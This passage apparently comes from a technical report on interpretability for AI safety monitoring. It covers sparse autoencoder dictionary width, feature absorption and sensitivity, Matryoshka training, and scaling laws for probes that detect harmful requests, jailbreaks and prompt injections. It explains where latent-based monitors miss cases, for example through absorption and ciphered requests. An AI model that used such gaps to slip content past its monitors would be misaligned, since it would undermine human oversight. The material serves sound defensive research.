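Templeton and colleagues then compared four families in more detail: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each, choosing single words with few other meanings. To estimate how common each concept was, they searched text similar to the SAE's training data for the word with a space on either side. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cutoff was about the same in all four families. At least for names of things,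 frequency seems to affect whether a concept gets a latent more than subject does.

The method can miss latents because it checks only the five strongest. In another experiment, the prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, without naming the state or the team. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked 97th and 70th by strength. A user's purpose is often implied in the same way, so this kind of search is better at finding latents for boroughs than for purposes. The method can also overcount the concepts that have their own latent, because it does not test the latents' sensitivity.

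### How rare a concept can be

A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive latents. In the largest, a concept therefore needed roughly one mention per 12 million tokens for an even chance of inclusion. That is about 9 million words, or 90 long novels.

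Templeton and colleagues suggest that this may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the thousandth most common item in a collection is about a thousandth as common as the first. If latents go to the most common concepts first, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would then include concepts ten times rarer. Under the measured rule, reaching concepts 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as many latents, compared with 100 times as many in the budgeting model with $\alpha = 0.5$. But the rule comes from only three dictionaries, and the widest had 12 times as many alive latents as the narrowest, so it may not hold far outside that range.

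In the earlier example, each of 1,000 chemicals came up once per million tokens, and one mention in 1,000 was harmful. Harmful mentions of one particular chemical therefore occur once per billion tokens. Under the rule, a latent for them would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, over 80 times as many as the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Harmful purpose across all the chemicals occurs once per million tokens, so it would have an even chance of getting a latent in the narrowest of that model's three dictionaries, provided the model represents it in the same way for each chemical.

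Training a dictionary with a billion alive latents would take an extremely large amount of computing power, which grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect the tokens to grow in proportion to the latents, because an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each concept. On that reasoning, 80 times as many latents would take 6,400 times as much computing power. They think it likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude short of containing everything the model represents, and that finding all of it with this method would take much more computing power than training the model did. Making a subject more common in the training text, as researchers have done with biology, takes less.

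The evidence for this rule covers only concepts with a single-word name. Templeton and colleagues did not test it on distinctions of purpose, and it may well not hold for them, because a purpose has no fixed word to count. The vector that represents a purpose in the activations may also be short, in which case the purpose would have to occur more often to get its own latent.

A concept without its own latent may still be identifiable from several others. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents in the widest dictionary responded to:

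- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Without the first latent, the other four together would still leave little doubt about which bridge the text meant. The 40% of London boroughs that lack their own latent may also be identifiable from combinations of other latents, though the study did not test this.

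### The dictionaries that outside researchers can use

Anthropic has not released the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI has not released the one that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained on GPT-4 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, although it published a tool for viewing the latents. That dictionary has 16 million latents, of which 7% are dead. The remaining 15 million or so outnumber the live latents in the widest Claude dictionary, which is twice as wide. Without measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90% died in the team's tests. A low share of dead latents is evidence that the dictionary is using its capacity, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that further tests are needed to establish that the live ones match concepts in the model.

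Open dictionaries are much narrower. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which covers all sizes of its Gemma 3 models and which it believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 260,000 latents, but only four layers of each model have one with a million (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The widest dictionaries are no wider than those in the first Gemma Scope, released in 2024. That release had million-latent dictionaries at three layers of two models, according to AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of Google's description.

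The suites that followed in 2026 are narrower still. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare their own suite with several others. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to all of them, and every latent in the open dictionaries were alive, the cutoffs would be:

| Dictionaries | Greatest width | Even chance of a latent at one mention per |
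|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | 65,000 | 65,000 tokens |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | 80,000 | 80,000 tokens |
| Llama Scope (2024) | 130,000 | 130,000 tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025), every layer | 260,000 | 260,000 tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025), four layers per model | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024), not released | 34 million | 12 million tokens |
| GPT-4 (2024), not released | 16 million | 15 million tokens |

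In Qwen-Scope, a concept would need to appear about once per short novel's worth of text to get its own latent. Many dangerous chemicals are rarer than that in ordinary text. If an open dictionary has no latent for one of them, that is little evidence about whether a wider dictionary would have one. These cutoffs are rough because the suites' models, training methods and text differ from those in the original study.

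### Do latents split by topic or by purpose?

Wider dictionaries capture rarer concepts and also show feature splitting, in which more specific latents replace a general one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their narrowest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. The San Francisco latents in the two wider dictionaries point in directions close to that of the single latent in the narrowest.

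The number of San Francisco latents grew almost in proportion to the number of alive latents. If every concept split at that rate, wider dictionaries would have no latents left for new concepts. But the two wider dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake latents, and no nearby latent in the narrowest dictionary seems to be related to them.

The San Francisco latent splits by subject matter, and the published neighborhoods of latents are mostly organized the same way. Around a latent for immunology, for example, there are separate groups for particular diseases, organs and techniques such as vaccination. A latent for biological weapons would be more useful to a monitor if it split into defense, research and attack.

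Templeton and colleagues also list latents on dangerous subjects, with short descriptions written mostly by Claude. A selection gives some idea of how the narrowest and widest dictionaries divide these subjects:

| Subject | 1 million latents | 34 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and weapons | Making weapons or drugs | How to make drugs; precursors for illegal drugs and explosives; bomb-making and terrorist tactics |
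| Biological weapons | Biological weapons and warfare | Making viruses more transmissible or virulent; smallpox; use of biological and chemical weapons by terrorists; accidental release or intentional misuse |
| Terrorism | People planning attacks; concern about the risk of attacks | Terrorists, rogue groups or states acquiring weapons of mass destruction |

Most of the finer latents differ by subject, such as drugs, explosives or viruses. One combines accidental release with intentional misuse, which a safety policy would need to separate. The terrorism row is more encouraging, because even the narrowest dictionary has separate latents for planning attacks and worrying about them. This distinction is closer to one of purpose, although a thriller, a court report and a real plan could all describe people planning an attack.

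Other latents depend on context, as a latent for a user's purpose would have to. One latent in the narrowest dictionary fires on the name of a computer function if the function adds numbers. In a test, it fired on the name "bar" when the function added numbers but not when it multiplied them. The widest dictionary has a latent for sarcastic praise, which can use the same words as sincere praise. So a single latent can represent a distinction that the words alone do not determine. It is not known whether any latent distinguishes between users' reasons for asking about a chemical.

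The list is weak evidence about splitting. The researchers selected these latents for their relevance to safety and didn't trace which latents in the widest dictionary came from which in the narrowest. The SAE's training text also contained none of the chat-formatted data used to train Claude, so the SAE had little opportunity to learn how harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Gemma Scope 2 may do better because McDougall and colleagues made a second version of every dictionary by training it further on conversations. But they started from the ordinary dictionaries, so many latents may have kept their earlier meanings.

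### Wider dictionaries do not settle on one set of units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that splitting does not eventually stop at a final list of basic concepts, which might have included the ones a policy needs. They use "canonical units" to mean a list that is unique and complete, and whose members cannot be broken down further.

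To test completeness, they moved latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent supplies information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched any latent in the narrower dictionary.

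In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, 657 of the wider dictionary's latents (about 43%) were novel by this measure. One of them fires on "make sure". The narrower dictionary's error was 22% higher on text where that latent fires than on other text, while the wider dictionary's error was 13% higher. The narrower dictionary was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

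Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary at once, as if the wider one had merged them. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from another GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the units, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

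These decompositions are incomplete, since the units account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder may include whatever is particular to Einstein. Still, they are evidence from a real language model that wide dictionaries contain combined latents like those in the artificial experiments. A latent for harmful purpose could therefore exist in a narrow dictionary and be replaced by many topic-specific latents in a wider one. This gives a safety team reason to try several widths for a given task, as Leask and colleagues recommend. Their experiments covered two small models and dictionaries of fewer than 100,000 latents, so they don't establish what happens in dictionaries with millions of latents.

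### Why lower error need not mean finer categories

Reconstruction error does improve predictably with width. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for GPT-4 that gives the error from the number of latents, $n$, and the number active on each token. With 32 active latents, it simplifies to

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20,$$

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activations. A million latents give an error of about 0.36, and 16 million give 0.30. If the formula held that far, a billion would give 0.25. The constant 0.20 would remain at any width. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of it may be noise with no structure for latents to capture. Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

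The reconstructions lose enough information to make the model much worse. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with those from the 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Average error over all tokens barely reflects whether a dictionary captures a rare distinction. Suppose harmful purpose affects one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance there. Losing the distinction completely would raise a dictionary's average error by only 0.0000001. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers the error by more than 500,000 times that amount, whether or not the larger dictionary captures the distinction.

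Lower error can also come from latents that add no new categories. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, error usually fell when they replaced latents in a narrow dictionary with finer versions of them. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a dictionary with infinitely many latents and one active per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible point. We would learn nothing from those latents about how the model organizes concepts. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare dictionaries of different widths by error alone.

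A more direct test is to choose a known distinction and find the single latent that best separates its two sides. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and the language of a text. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better. This is the best evidence here that added width produces more useful latents. However, the researchers chose concepts they expected a good dictionary to contain, and acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural.

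Later results on width are mixed. In Gemma Scope 2, wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and a language model could explain their latents about as well as those of narrower ones. He and colleagues found an exception in the smallest Qwen3 model they studied. For the outputs of its attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, a dictionary of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than one of 16,000. They suggest that the wider dictionary had split stable latents into less consistent ones and that absorption had made this worse, but they did not test either explanation.

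## How often latents miss the cases they are named for

A dictionary's latent for a concept may stay off in many texts where the concept appears. Researchers need examples with undisputed labels to measure these misses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, because anyone can check that "short" begins with S.

### Testing latents on spelling

The model must also be able to do the task, since otherwise a latent's failure to activate would prove nothing. Language models receive whole tokens rather than letters, but Gemma 2 2B can still name the first letter of many words. The researchers prompted it with a few worked examples (T for "tartan", M for "mirth") followed by another word, such as "dog". They recorded the activations at that word and trained a dense probe for each of the 26 letters, keeping 20% of the words for testing. Then they searched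 the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe.

For every letter, one latent or at most a couple stood out clearly. But these latents classified words less well than the probes did in every dictionary. A linear classifier could therefore read the first letter from the activations, but the best single latent captured only part of that information.

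Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the words starting with its letter on which it fires. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. A monitor built on a low-L0 dictionary would thus tend to miss more cases, while a high-L0 one would tend to raise more false alarms. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because the results also varied by letter.

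### The word "short"

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, which a latent could reach with, for example, 95% precision and 71% recall. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fired on that word instead.

To find out which latent the model was using, the researchers ablated latents one at a time, setting each one's strength to zero and measuring how much less the model favored the right letter over the others. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent. This latent also carries the word's meaning, so the effect could have come from the meaning rather than the letter. The researchers therefore removed only the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S probe and repeated the ablation. It no longer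 had a significant effect, so the S component had been responsible.

In this example of feature absorption in a real model, the S component of latent 1085 is easy to overlook because the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

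### Counting absorbed cases

Chanin and colleagues then turned this case study into a measurement that they could repeat on hundreds of dictionaries:

1. They find the latents that detect a letter. There may be several, because of feature splitting. One dictionary, for example, has separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". An extra latent counts if adding it to a k-sparse probe raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
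2. They collect the words that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 such words, they take a random sample of 200.
3. They ablate the latents that do fire on each word. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

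The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

This is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words on which the main latent still fires weakly, and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

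Wider dictionaries and dictionaries with a lower L0 had higher absorption rates. The researchers also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 and TopK designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. At that rate, the S latent and its counterparts missed about half of the words that the probes got right, because other latents had absorbed them.

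The extra latents that let a wider dictionary cover rarer concepts can therefore also take cases away from its general latents.

### Sensitivity beyond first letters

Most latents have no list of correct cases to check against, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated test cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired, mostly its strongest examples. They had GPT-4.1 mini use these to write ten new texts of the same kind, then counted how many made the latent fire.

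Sensitivity is usually defined using texts that match a latent's description, but Tian and colleagues deliberately left the description out of their prompt for generating new texts. If a latent called "watermelons" responds only to watermelons as food, it will miss a text about growing them because its name is too broad. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. A safety team that picks latents by name would face both inaccurate names and latents that fail to activate on relevant texts, so its miss rates could be higher than the ones this method gives.

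The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million latents. Of the latents tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a clear name is weak evidence that a latent is reliable.

Poor imitation of real examples explains few of the generated texts' failures to activate a latent. Annotators compared the generated texts with real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave real examples the same rating 83% of the time.

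Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they compared at smaller widths. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, which agrees with the first-letter results.

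These averages look much better than an absorption rate of 0.49, but they aren't directly comparable with it. The sensitivity study mostly tests whether a latent fires consistently on text like its own examples, while the first-letter study tests whether it covers the whole concept. Latent 6510, for instance, never fires on "short", so "short" is not among its examples, and a model imitating those examples would rarely write it. The generated texts can therefore leave out the cases that another latent has absorbed.

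Tian and colleagues also had to exclude 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the million-latent ones. To be included, a latent had to fire in at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens and keep firing when they cut the passages to ten tokens on either side. These rules favor common latents that need little context.

### When the general latent fires weakly

The absorption rate counts only cases where the general latent is completely off. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this hard absorption. They also describe a soft form, in which both latents fire but the general one is weaker when the specific one is stronger. In their example, the general concept is tennis and the specific one is a tennis racket. Clearer evidence of a tennis racket should also be evidence of tennis, so the two latents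 should usually strengthen together.

One study tested six SAE designs on activations from image models, and linked two latents as general and specific if the general one usually fired whenever the specific one did. In an ordinary TopK dictionary, the activation strengths of linked latents were largely inconsistent, even though the linking rule had excluded the pairs with the most hard absorption. A design with a built-in hierarchy made linked latents fire together more often, but their strengths were still poorly correlated.

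A weaker general latent is not always a mistake. A model can be confident that a picture shows an egg but not that it is a chicken's egg. Grandien and colleagues therefore judge the pattern across a dataset rather than in each image. They did not test text, though partial absorption in the artificial data weakened the general latent in a similar way.

Soft absorption could cause a monitor to rank messages in the wrong order. For example, detailed instructions for a pipe bomb might activate a bomb-making latent strongly but the weapons latent only weakly, and so get a lower weapons score than a vague remark about guns.

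### Training nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In their main experiment, the smallest used the first 2,048 latents, the next used the first 6,144, and the largest used all 65,536. Apart from a term that keeps latents from dying, the loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors:

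$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the S latent stopped firing on "short", the smallest dictionary would have no latent to replace it, and its reconstruction error would rise. Training therefore favors an S latent that keeps firing on "short".

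At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49 in a BatchTopK dictionary and 0.05 in the Matryoshka one. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, so the number active can vary from token to token. The Matryoshka dictionary also needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

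Bussmann and colleagues also found an example that depends on meaning instead of spelling. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the dictionary of 300 latents, a latent for female words fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily".

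The protection depends on which nested dictionary each latent first appears in. If a general latent and a specific one first appear in the same dictionary, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, and absorption carries no extra penalty. The smallest dictionaries mostly hold common concepts, so a general latent for nerve agents might first appear in a larger one, alongside latents for particular agents, and fail to activate on cases those latents cover.

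*Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, describes another drawback of nesting. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but its narrow inner dictionaries mix correlated concepts more, so a monitor might miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. Chanin and colleagues partly fix this by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, with each counting 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. This version did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing and feature splitting, and still had little absorption. However, they show that a single weight cannot always cancel both problems for every concept.

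Nesting does not prevent all misses either. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width in Matryoshka dictionaries too, and Grandien and colleagues found that these dictionaries reduced hard absorption but still had soft absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee the same useful latents in every training run, so a team that retrained its SAE would have to choose and test its latents again.

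Matryoshka training is already widely used. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were trained with it, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), so researchers who use them get its benefits and drawbacks by default.

### Newer remedies

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce absorption without nesting. They argue that ordinary sparsity penalties apply to each token separately, so they cannot capture a concept switching latents between tokens. Their method adds a penalty for pairs of latents that point in similar directions, based on how strongly each latent activates across a whole batch.

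To see why the batch matters, suppose a general concept is present on 100 tokens and a specific one on 20 of them, each with strength 1. The batch penalty for a latent is the square root of the sum of its squared strengths.

| | Total strength (L1) | Batch cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 100 + 20 = 120 | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 |
| Specific latent absorbs the general direction | 80 + 28.3 = 108.3 | 8.9 + 6.3 = 15.3 |

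Absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the batch penalty. C²R also multiplies the batch penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two latents, so separate latents at right angles incur no batch penalty. This further weakens the incentive for absorption.

Jin and colleagues compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B, with five training runs for each. The dictionaries had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. One of the methods, OrtSAE, is an earlier method that pushes the directions of latents apart. The prediction score is 1 if replacing the activations with the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

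| Method | Absorption rate | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |

C²R removes about two-thirds of the absorption without lowering the prediction score. Matryoshka training removes more but slightly lowers the score. The gap between C²R and OrtSAE is no larger than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.02 for each method.

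Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. These scores do not measure that drawback, which matters for safety policies. For example, latents for counterfeit money and stage money could well be moderately similar, and a penalty on similar latents might merge them.

In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) instead change the training text. They replace 30% of the tokens with "..." before the language model reads them, to break up words that often occur together. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with only 4,096 latents this way. At an L0 of 20, masking raised an absorption score (higher is better) from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma 2 2B and from 86.1 to 88.5 for the smaller Pythia-160m. The gains shrank with more active latents, and masking slightly lowered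 Gemma's score at an L0 of 80 and above. It is not obvious why masking helps with first letters, because "short" begins with S whatever words surround it.

Masking also improved probes on eight out-of-distribution datasets, by 2.4% for Gemma and 1.5% for Pythia, though dense probes still did better. It made reconstruction slightly worse at low L0. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these gains is due to chance.

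Small differences between SAE scores call for caution. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and on several common benchmarks a different SAE scored best in each round. Scores on two benchmarks, which test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact, could even get worse as training went on. Bussmann and colleagues had relied on both to argue that Matryoshka latents isolate concepts better. Chanin did not audit the absorption rate, because it measures one fault rather than overall quality. The large drop in absorption with Matryoshka training is better supported, since Jin and colleagues also found it in their own runs.

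### From first letters to harmful requests

A latent labeled "harmful request" could have the same kind of gaps as the S latent. It could stay off for common types of request, such as phishing emails and drug recipes, if those types have latents of their own. Tian and colleagues use a harmful-request latent to explain why sensitivity matters, but they do not report measuring one. Their selection rules might well exclude such a latent, since it could be rare in ordinary text and depend on more than ten tokens of context.

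These rates do not apply to harmful requests. The word "short" always begins with S, but an email that imitates a bank may be a phishing attempt or part of a company's staff training. When the specific concept does not always imply the general one, theory predicts partial absorption, so a latent for harmful requests might more often fire weakly than not at all.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a request is harmful, which makes it unclear whether an inactive latent has missed anything. The absorption rate relies on a dense probe to identify the cases where a latent should have been active. A probe for first letters is easy to check, but a probe for harmful requests may have learned to detect the topic instead. The metric would then count harmless chemistry questions as misses.

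A request also gives a latent more chances to fire than a single word does. If a latent missed half of the relevant tokens at random, a monitor that took the maximum over five such tokens would miss only about 3% of requests. But the misses that absorption causes are not random. If a latent does not fire on "sarin" because another latent has absorbed it, it is likely to miss the word all five times it appears.

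A team testing such a latent would therefore need to count misses separately for each type of request. If phishing made up 10% of the harmful requests in a test set, a latent that never fired on phishing could still catch 90% of the harmful requests.

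## Whether the model's activations contain the distinction at all

A latent's failure to activate on a harmful request counts as a miss only if the model's activations encode the difference between that request and a harmless one. Dense probes can test for that difference, but a probe can also succeed by relying on telltale words, or fail because it was trained on too few labeled examples.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) addressed both problems by training probes on 20 language models, using up to a million labeled examples built from minimal pairs.

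### Why public safety datasets are too easy

Wu and Wei first probed 26 public safety datasets. On 14 of them, they could also score a classifier that uses only which words a text contains, not their order. Its AUROC was at least 0.70 on all 14 and close to 1 on some. With only 32 labels, probes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 on half of these datasets. The public datasets also had too few labels to show how much a probe improves with more labels.

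### Six datasets of minimal pairs

They therefore built six datasets, each with at least a million training examples and a separate test set of 36,000:

| Dataset | What the two texts share | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A factual statement, apart from one answer | Whether the answer is true |
| Sycophancy | A user's wording and an assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is true |
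| Policy violation | A request, usually with a response | Which policy clause appears with it |
| General harm | As many words as possible | Whether the request is harmful |
| Jailbreak | A template or code meant to defeat safeguards | The request inside it |
| Prompt injection | Data that an AI agent reads, such as an email | The request hidden in it |

For general harm, Claude rewrote requests from 31 public sources in words a real person might use, and gave each a harmless twin. One source request was about how to make counterfeit money. Claude rewrote it as "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and in the twin replaced "twenty pound" with "stage money", which is almost exactly the difference between a counterfeiter's request and a prop maker's.

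Most pairs are less closely matched. The median pair differs by seven words, and only 15% differ by three or fewer. In one pair, the harmful text is a request for a chant about liberal men being soft, to shout outside a public meeting. Its counterpart is a request for a question about the liberal record on housing, to ask inside the meeting. A probe could separate the two texts by topic or tone.

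Some word cues also remain. Among about 523,000 pairs, "never" appeared in only the harmful request 13,896 more times than in only the harmless one. A round of edits reduced this surplus to 7,377. A check of the labels flagged 5% of pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs, so questionable labels may explain some of the probes' errors on this dataset.

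### Two kinds of probe

The 20 models are base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Seven are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other 13 come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. For each model and dataset, Wu and Wei trained probes on ten training-set sizes, from 32 labels to a million.

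The study compared two linear probes. The last-token probe reads one layer at the last token. The other, called CC++ after the Anthropic system it comes from, reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores over neighboring tokens and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

An SAE usually reads a single layer, so its input is closer to the last-token probe's than to the CC++ probe's. On the truth dataset with a million labels, the CC++ probe's AUROC was higher than the last-token probe's by 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. A single layer of a large model may therefore contain nearly all the information that the CC++ probe can use. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, and the last layer was noticeably worse.

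### How low the error can go

Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error falls as a power law in the model's size:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the predicted error for a model with 1 billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls as models grow. For general harm on Qwen2.5, the CC++ probe has $A = 0.054$ and $\alpha = 0.412$. The largest model has 72.7 billion parameters, so its predicted error is $0.054 \times 72.7^{-0.412} \approx 0.009$, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.991.

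The error floors below come from this formula, and the last column comes from the measured results:

| Dataset | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Floor, 0.5B model | Floor, 7B model | Floor, 72B model | Labels for an error of 0.10, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 120 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.113 | 0.071 | 20,000 |

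The largest model's activations clearly contain much of what separates the harmful requests from their harmless twins. Whether that is enough for a monitor depends on the false-positive rate. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculation, a monitor that flagged 1% of the harmless examples would catch about 84% of the harmful examples for general harm, 43% of the violations and 40% of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks. The same threshold would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic, because every harmless example here is a close twin of a harmful one.

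Part of the jailbreak error may come from requests the model cannot read. One in five examples has a request written in code, such as a cipher that shifts every letter by three places. If a model could decode none of them, these examples alone would add at least 0.02 to the error.

Larger models had lower error in all 30 combinations of dataset and model family, but sometimes only slightly. For policy violation on Gemma-4, $\alpha$ is 0.04, so doubling the model's size reduces error by about 3%. Assistant training may also reduce error. With 100,000 labels on the truth dataset, the assistant versions of the Qwen2.5 models had 13% to 40% less error than the base versions.

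### What more labels add

With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between 0.5 and the floor. For the CC++ probe, Wu and Wei describe it as

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

where $D$ is the number of labels and $B$ is a constant for each dataset and model family. The fraction is 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels accumulate. For jailbreaks on Qwen2.5, $B$ is 2,135. The formula puts the 7B model halfway to its floor after about 770 labels, and the 72B model after about 250. It is only approximate, with a typical miss of 0.025 on this dataset and more on some others.

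A probe's failure with a few hundred labels is weak evidence that the activations lack a distinction. On the 72B model, a probe needs over 700 times as many labels to reach an error of 0.10 for policy violation as for general harm. The simpler last-token probe is the better choice when labels are scarce. On the truth dataset, it beat the CC++ probe on every Qwen2.5 model until there were at least 10,000 labels.

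### Matching content to a policy clause

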